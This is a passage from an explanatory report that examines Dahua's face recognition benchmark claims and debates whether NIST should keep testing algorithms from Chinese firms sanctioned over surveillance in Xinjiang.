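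MOTA also gives little weight to whether the software keeps following the same person, which matters a lot in surveillance. Identity switches made up less than 1% of HDTR's errors. IDF1, the last column, measures how consistently a tracker identifies people. HDTR and ISDH_HDAv2 are more than 17 points apart on IDF1, despite their nearly equal MOTA. Dahua did not publish its IDF1, so its first place does not show how well its tracker could follow one person through a crowd.

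### "World leading"

Dahua used most of these results to make claims about the whole company. It said the tracking record showed its "world leading position" in the field, and that the KITTI results put it in the lead in optical flow too. In 2016 it announced that its face recognition was ahead of Google, Facebook, Baidu and Tencent. SecurityWorldMarket's *Dahua sets a new benchmark in facial recognition* (2016) attributes this claim to the company, while SecurityInformed reported it as fact.

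The claim was true of the LFW table at the time, at least for Baidu, but it does not show that Dahua had better face recognition than those companies. The table compared only the systems the companies had chosen to submit, some more than a year old. The teams had also trained on different photos. *Labeled Faces in the Wild* (Huang and Learned-Miller, 2014) had already identified this as a major obstacle to fair comparison, because a higher score may come from more training data instead of a better algorithm.

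Such announcements were common in the industry. In PR Newswire's *Yi+ Tops the Chart for "Labeled Faces in the Wild" (LFW)*, another Chinese company claims to have surpassed the technology giants and describes the benchmark much as Dahua does. *Yitu Technology won first place in prestigious global facial recognition benchmark test*, a PR Newswire announcement by Dahua's competitor Yitu, appears to put Dahua's 99.78% in fourth place and notes that NIST, unlike LFW, keeps its test data private.

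None of Dahua's seven announcements of the results above mentions NIST. Most came before its strongest NIST results, but the April 2021 announcement appeared eight months after Dahua ranked third in the 1:1 test. It is unclear whether Dahua advertised its NIST ranks elsewhere, such as in brochures, annual reports or Chinese-language announcements.

### From winning entry to product

Dahua repeatedly said the winning technology was already in use. It linked the tracking method to new cameras, video recorders and servers; the KITTI flow methods to dual-lens and panoramic cameras; and the text recognition to its traffic systems. It named no product models and did not say how much of each winning entry the products contained.

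Many of the entries were too large to put in a camera unchanged. In five of the seven announcements, Dahua said it had combined several models, which usually raises accuracy but multiplies the computing required. The LFW entry used 30 neural networks. Dahua said it had developed ways to reduce computation for real applications, but it did not publish the accuracy of the reduced version. EdgeFace-S, a model designed for small devices, has since matched the LFW entry's 99.78% accuracy, according to HyperAI.

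Dahua said that it could read tilted number plates with up to 99.99% accuracy, but it did not describe the test. Its entry in the harder ICDAR task had read 82.76% of words correctly, though number plates are more uniform than street text and should be easier to read.

The most specific account of real use concerns the G20 summit in Hangzhou in September 2016. Dahua said its cameras compared live images with security blacklists and helped police arrest a number of fugitives. This is evidence that the system was in use and sometimes worked. But Dahua did not say how many people on the lists walked past unrecognised or how many false alarms the police had to check, so nobody can calculate an error rate. Dahua also said it had improved its algorithm with the large amount of video it had accumulated, but did not say where the video came from or whether the people in it had agreed to its use.

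Independent tests of finished products are rarer than leaderboards. Biometric Update's *IPVM launches evaluation of facial recognition systems in real-world conditions* reports that in 2023 the surveillance trade publication IPVM compared commercial face recognition systems from eight companies, including Dahua's rival Hikvision but not Dahua. IPVM varied the camera angle and lighting, and filmed people in groups and wearing accessories.

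IPVM found large differences between the systems, and many fell short of their makers' claims of 99% accuracy or more. Some did well with a small watchlist but struggled with a watchlist of almost 2,500 faces. Mert Karakaya, a research engineer at IPVM, said the accuracy claims came from "idealized or simplified testing environments" and that most errors arose when the camera captured the image. Better matching software cannot fully correct those errors, so a Dahua camera could have them too, however well its algorithm scored on a leaderboard.

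## Whether the US government should test algorithms from sanctioned Chinese firms

In October 2019 the Commerce Department put Dahua on the Entity List for its part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, in western China. NIST, part of the same department, kept testing Dahua's algorithms and publishing the scores, and ranked Dahua third ten months after the listing. None of the US restrictions on Dahua clearly forbids NIST from doing this. Critics object mainly that companies use the rankings to sell surveillance systems. Banning sanctioned companies from the tests would take away that advantage, but the US government would then know less about what those companies can do.

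### What the restrictions forbid

A committee chaired by the Commerce Department, with members from State, Defense and other departments, decides who goes on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) gives the committee's reasons for adding 28 Chinese organisations. Twenty were Xinjiang's Public Security Bureau and bodies under it, which the committee found to be acting against US foreign policy interests. The other eight were companies, including Dahua, Hikvision, SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, which it accused of "enabling" such acts. The committee needed only "reasonable cause to believe" this, a much lower standard than proof in court. Dahua's entry lists its headquarters in Hangzhou and two addresses in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital.

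The Entity List restricts what Americans may send to Dahua. With a few exceptions, the Commerce Department presumes that it will refuse an export licence. In a NIST test, Dahua sends its software to a US laboratory and gets back error rates that NIST publishes. US export rules generally do not cover published information.

Three other measures restrict Dahua's business in the United States.

| Measure | What it restricts | Why it does not appear to reach a free test |
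|---|---|---|
| Entity List (October 2019) | Exports of US goods, software and technology to Dahua | Dahua sends the software, and NIST publishes the results |
| Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for 2019 | Federal purchases of Dahua's video surveillance equipment, and federal contracts with companies that use it | NIST buys nothing |
| Covered List of the Federal Communications Commission (Dahua added in March 2021) | Approval of new Dahua surveillance equipment for the US market | The rule concerns devices for sale, not an algorithm in a laboratory |
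| Defense Department list of Chinese military companies (Dahua added in October 2022) | Defense Department contracts with listed companies, from June 2026 | NIST is in another department and awards no contract |

Private feedback is legally less clear than published scores, because feedback sent only to a company on the Entity List might count as an export of technology. In its 2024 video test, NIST sent developers report cards after the first phase and then gave them two months to submit again. Dahua did not enter that test.

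The Commerce Department has since relaxed the Entity List rules for work on technical standards, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains in *Export Controls Relaxed to Aid Participation in Standards-Related Activities*. It is not established whether a NIST test counts as such work. NIST testified in February 2020 that its evaluations help standards bodies by supplying data, which connects the tests to standards only indirectly.

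### A high rank as advertising

Yitu, a Shanghai company that the Commerce Department listed on the same day as Dahua, is the clearest example of how a NIST result can help sell a product. It came first in four categories of the 1:1 test in 2017. Biometric Update's *Yitu Technology ranks first in NIST global facial recognition benchmark test* called the test the "official guideline for U.S. government purchases". TechNode's *全球权威人脸识别竞赛成绩公布,中国人工智能算法继续领跑世界* (2018) used almost the same words when Yitu won again. The shared wording suggests a common source, perhaps Yitu's own publicity.

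The description is wrong, since NIST does not recommend products and no agency has to buy from the top of the table, but it exaggerates a real influence on buyers. Biometric Update's *Little overlap between NIST facial recognition testing leaders and U.S. government providers* summarises a 2019 Wired investigation into why Chinese companies advertise a US test. Wu Shuang, a Yitu scientist, told Wired that customers in China and abroad ask about the NIST results. An executive at NEC's American subsidiary said federal agencies do not buy without checking with NIST. The head of Ever AI, an American developer, reported a steady stream of customers since its results came out.

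Chinese media also presented the rankings as a national success. China Daily's *Chinese AI teams win big in global facial recognition competition* (2018) reported that Chinese algorithms had taken the top five places and that Yitu had won the "top prize" for the third time running. By then dozens of countries, including Zimbabwe, Pakistan and Ecuador, had bought Chinese face recognition products, according to the South China Morning Post's *How the US plans to crack down on Chinese facial recognition tech* (2019). It is not known how many of those sales depended on a NIST rank.

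One reply is that a high rank does not oblige the US government to buy anything. In 2018 the State Department passed over the top-ranked Russian and Chinese companies and chose Idemia's software to screen passport applications because it ranked highest in NIST's tests among the remaining suppliers. However, this does not address the concern that foreign buyers, who are free to ignore US restrictions, may take a high rank as American approval.

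NIST could reduce that risk without excluding any company, for instance by marking those on the Entity List in its tables. A buyer in Ecuador would then see a company's accuracy and its sanction together. A ban would go further, but it would not erase earlier results. A banned company could also still advertise its scores on public leaderboards, as Dahua had done since 2016.

The evidence on advertising is also weaker for Dahua than for Yitu, and it is not known how much Dahua's third place helped it sell cameras.

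### What an accuracy score leaves out

A buyer who relies on the ranking learns how often the algorithm mistakes one person for another, but not what else the company's software does. Biometric Update's *Surprises in China’s ongoing biometric surveillance of its Uyghurs* recalls a 2021 investigation in which IPVM and the Los Angeles Times alleged that Dahua's documents for Chinese police systems advertised "real-time Uyghur warnings". Such a system would alert the police when the software classifies a face on camera as Uyghur, whether or not that person is suspected of a crime.

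Dahua has defended itself against allegations that its products are at the core of mass repression. The allegation about ethnic alerts rests on more than one set of documents. IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* names Dahua, Hikvision and Uniview, China's three largest makers of security cameras, as suppliers of Uyghur detection. It also identifies a dozen Chinese police departments that use such technology. That number shows there was a market for it, but not how many of the departments used Dahua's version.

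NIST's 1:1 and 1:N tests do not cover ethnicity classification, which can sort people into groups without identifying any of them. A company could sell an ethnicity classifier alongside an excellent matching algorithm without affecting its NIST score.

NIST studies whether algorithms make more errors with some groups than others. Its December 2019 report covered nearly 200 algorithms and more than 18 million images. But a system with equal error rates could still harm Uyghurs. If the police use it to track them, better accuracy makes the tracking more effective.

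In Kaye's article about NIST's 1:N results of November 2018, *This little-known facial-recognition accuracy test has big influence*, Grother said the agency evaluates how algorithms respond to particular images and faces. He said that whether someone could use a system to discriminate was outside its scope. Marissa Gerchick and Matt Cagle of the American Civil Liberties Union argue that companies and legislators forget this limit when they use misleading test scores to justify the spread of face recognition, and so understate the threat to civil rights.

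Their objection applies to American companies too, so it is a stronger argument for better explanations of the scores than for a ban on particular countries. Buyers and trade bodies can also judge a supplier on other grounds. In 2021 the Security Industry Association, a US trade group, cut its ties with Dahua, according to Biometric Update's *Some in biometric surveillance industry think Uyghur-targeting vendors are getting a pass*.

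### Whether testing improves surveillance

When the Commerce Department announced the 2019 listings, Secretary Wilbur Ross said they would ensure that US technologies "are not used to repress defenseless minority populations" (Surfaro, 2019, *Impact Expected From Commerce Department's Rules on Largest Chinese Video Surveillance*). If NIST's results help a listed company build better software, the tests work against that aim.

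NIST's own descriptions of its tests give this argument some support. In the February 2020 testimony, it said that its evaluations "advance the technology" by finding and reporting weaknesses. Grother told Kaye that developers generally have no idea how their algorithms compare with their competitors'. Testing on a secret set of millions of real border and police photos can show them how they compare.

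Dahua's record is consistent with this. NIST published the scores of dahua-003 in September 2019. Dahua-004 followed three months later and did much better at matching visa portraits to border photos, one of dahua-003's weakest categories. Dahua may have seen the weakness in NIST's table and worked on it. But Dahua also used a larger model, and it may have started that work before September, so the scores alone cannot show what NIST's feedback contributed.

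NIST's tests give developers limited feedback, since NIST keeps the photos secret and restricts how often a developer can submit. The industry's biggest gains seem to have come from sources other than this feedback. Kaye attributes the drop in failed 1:N searches, from 4% in 2014 to 0.2% in 2018, to neural networks. Dahua also has its own video to test on. A ban would deprive it of a good independent measurement, but probably would not set its research back far.

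Excluding these firms could also have unwelcome effects. Qi Deng, an AI researcher at Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University in Suzhou, told the South China Morning Post that US restrictions strengthen the view in China that the country must rely on its own technology. Sourabh Gupta of the Institute for China-America Studies warned that cutting off Chinese researchers might feel satisfying, but that the United States would lose information and profits in the long run. Both comments are predictions, not measurements of what happens when firms leave NIST's tests, though the loss of information, at least, is easy to see in the rankings.

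### The people in the photos

Os Keyes, Nikki Stevens and Jacqueline Wernimont raised a different objection in Slate in 2019, based on public documents and material obtained through freedom of information requests. Their main accusation was that the US government, researchers and companies had tested face recognition on immigrants, abused children and dead people "all without consent", as reproduced in beSpacific's *Government Is Using Most Vulnerable People to Test Facial Recognition Software*.

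Biometric Update's *Researchers say NIST biometric datasets include images of vulnerable individuals* reports that one set of photos supplied by the FBI contains mugshots taken before trial, and that Black people appear in 47.5% of its photos but made up 12.6% of the US population. NIST also released some datasets for anyone to download, so the assurance that the test photos never leave NIST applies only to the sequestered datasets.

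Jennifer Huergo, NIST's director of media relations, replied that other agencies had collected the photos in the course of their own work. The child exploitation images stayed at the Department of Homeland Security. An official from the agency later told Scientific American that photos from other agencies pass a human-subject, legal and privacy review before NIST receives them.

These answers address security and legality, but they do not show that anyone in the photos agreed to take part. A review board's approval is not the same as consent from the people pictured. US visa applicants had little choice about supplying a photo and no reason to expect that it would help a surveillance company test its software.

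Banning Chinese companies from the tests would do little about the use of immigrants' photos without consent, because NIST would still use the same photos to test algorithms from Idemia, NEC and every other developer. Keyes and colleagues did not propose a ban, at least in the published summaries of their article. They wanted ethicists and advocates for immigrants, children and other vulnerable groups to write the rules for face recognition, and they considered NIST unfit to do so. Dahua's listing does make using the photos harder to justify, because the results may help a company that the US government accuses of enabling human rights abuses.

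US taxpayers also pay for the tests, which are free to developers. NIST could charge foreign companies a fee, which would address the complaint about money but not the one about consent.

### What the government learns

NIST runs the tests to inform US agencies, but Grother told Wired that it also tries to "bring sunlight and oxygen to the marketplace."

A test that excluded Chinese and Russian firms would have given the US government a less complete picture of the field in August 2020. According to Biometric Update, seven of the ten leading entries in that month's ranking were Chinese and one was Russian. The other two came from VisionLabs, based in the Netherlands, and the American company Paravision. Without the Chinese and Russian entries, a US official could have concluded that Paravision was second in the world, when several Chinese developers, including Dahua, were ahead of it.

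A complete ranking also lets US agencies see what they give up when they refuse to buy from a country. In 2018, the State Department could choose Idemia knowing how far its algorithms were behind those of the Chinese and Russian leaders.

However, the table includes only companies that choose to enter. Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM stayed out of the 2018 test. Dahua has no known entry after December 2020, so the government cannot learn from NIST how good Dahua's algorithms are today. A company can also hold back its best software, so its score is a minimum estimate of what the company can do.

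NIST could in principle test sanctioned companies' algorithms and keep the results within the government. The government would still learn how well the algorithms perform, without giving the companies results to advertise. But publicity is a large part of what companies get from taking part, and most would have little reason to submit their software without it.

On the arguments alone, the case for open testing seems somewhat stronger, because the information is useful and specific and the images used for ranking stay secret. A ban would mostly stop companies from using their scores as advertising, and a clear label could reduce that benefit with fewer drawbacks. Someone who thinks a US agency should give no help at all to companies involved in the abuses in Xinjiang could reasonably disagree, since even a labelled score helps them.

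### Attempts to exclude Chinese companies

Congress was discussing the issue before Dahua's listing. In spring 2019 Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, drafted the End Support of Digital Authoritarianism Act. It would have kept companies from China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and other countries that consistently violate human rights out of the FRVT. Because the ban depended on a company's country rather than its conduct, it would have covered Chinese developers with no known link to Xinjiang. The draft would also have required a government report within 12 months on how foreign governments use AI for repression.

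Schatz's draft bill went to NIST for comment in May 2019, and the South China Morning Post obtained it through a freedom of information request. NIST declined to say whether it supported the bill. In an internal email, its congressional liaison Linda Acierto wrote that access to the test by "foreign bad actors" would be a "recurring concern", and that the subject had also come up at a Senate hearing in April.

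Gupta expected the measure to become law in some form, as Biometric Update's *Biometrics companies from China and Russia could be banned from NIST FRVT* also reported. The measure did not stop Chinese companies from taking part, and there is no sign that Schatz formally introduced it. In March 2024 Megvii, which had been on the Entity List for more than four years, was still among the top-ranked developers in NIST's results, according to Perala.

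A similar dispute arose in 2025 over fingerprint scanners. On 15 July the leaders of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) sent the FBI a letter asking it to stop certifying biometric devices from Chinese companies linked to the military or to surveillance. They counted 32 Chinese companies on the FBI's list of certified products and said 14 of them had ties to the Chinese state. They were most alarmed that the FBI had certified a Hikvision fingerprint reader that year. Dahua was not among the 32, and the letter mentions it only as a business partner of another company's owner.

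The committee's leaders, Republican John Moolenaar and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, argued that certification gives a company the FBI's "seal of approval", which it can use to sell worldwide. They accepted that the Hikvision device might fall outside Section 889 because it cannot route or redirect user data, but they still considered the certification unacceptable, given Hikvision's deep involvement in Chinese surveillance.

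The same reasoning could apply to NIST, but less strongly, because the FBI tells buyers that a finished product meets its standard, while NIST measures a prototype and expressly does not approve it. NIST's table also includes even the company that ranks last, whereas the FBI lists only devices that meet its requirements. The committee asked the FBI for a written answer within 30 days. It is unclear what the FBI replied or whether it removed any products.

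The most recent proposal would prohibit the use of federal research awards for collaboration with companies on any of more than a dozen US restricted lists, including all four lists and measures that apply to Dahua. It appears in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a draft amendment to the House defence bill dated 16 June. The ban had appeared by 13 May in a draft bill, the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026).

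The amendment does not mention NIST's tests and probably would not stop them. It applies to people and organisations that receive or work under a federal research award, such as a university with a grant. NIST runs the evaluation itself, and Dahua would receive no award. The amendment might restrict the tests if NIST paid a contractor to help, because its definition of collaboration includes exchanging research results and giving access to software or data. Agency heads could grant waivers. The draft leaves the sponsor's name blank, and it is not clear whether the House ever voted on it.

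NIST itself does not appear to have closed the tests to any country. Its new entry requirement for 1:N tests concerns accuracy, not nationality.

At a hearing in March 2026, Senator Ed Markey asked Arvind Raman, the nominee to lead NIST, to commit to continued testing and full public access to the results. Raman said he did not know the exact status of the programme and promised only to keep NIST a leader in measuring AI, according to Biometric Update's *NIST nominee pressed on AI standards, facial recognition oversight*. If NIST stopped publishing, Chinese companies could no longer advertise new NIST rankings, but buyers would lose an independent check on any company's claims.
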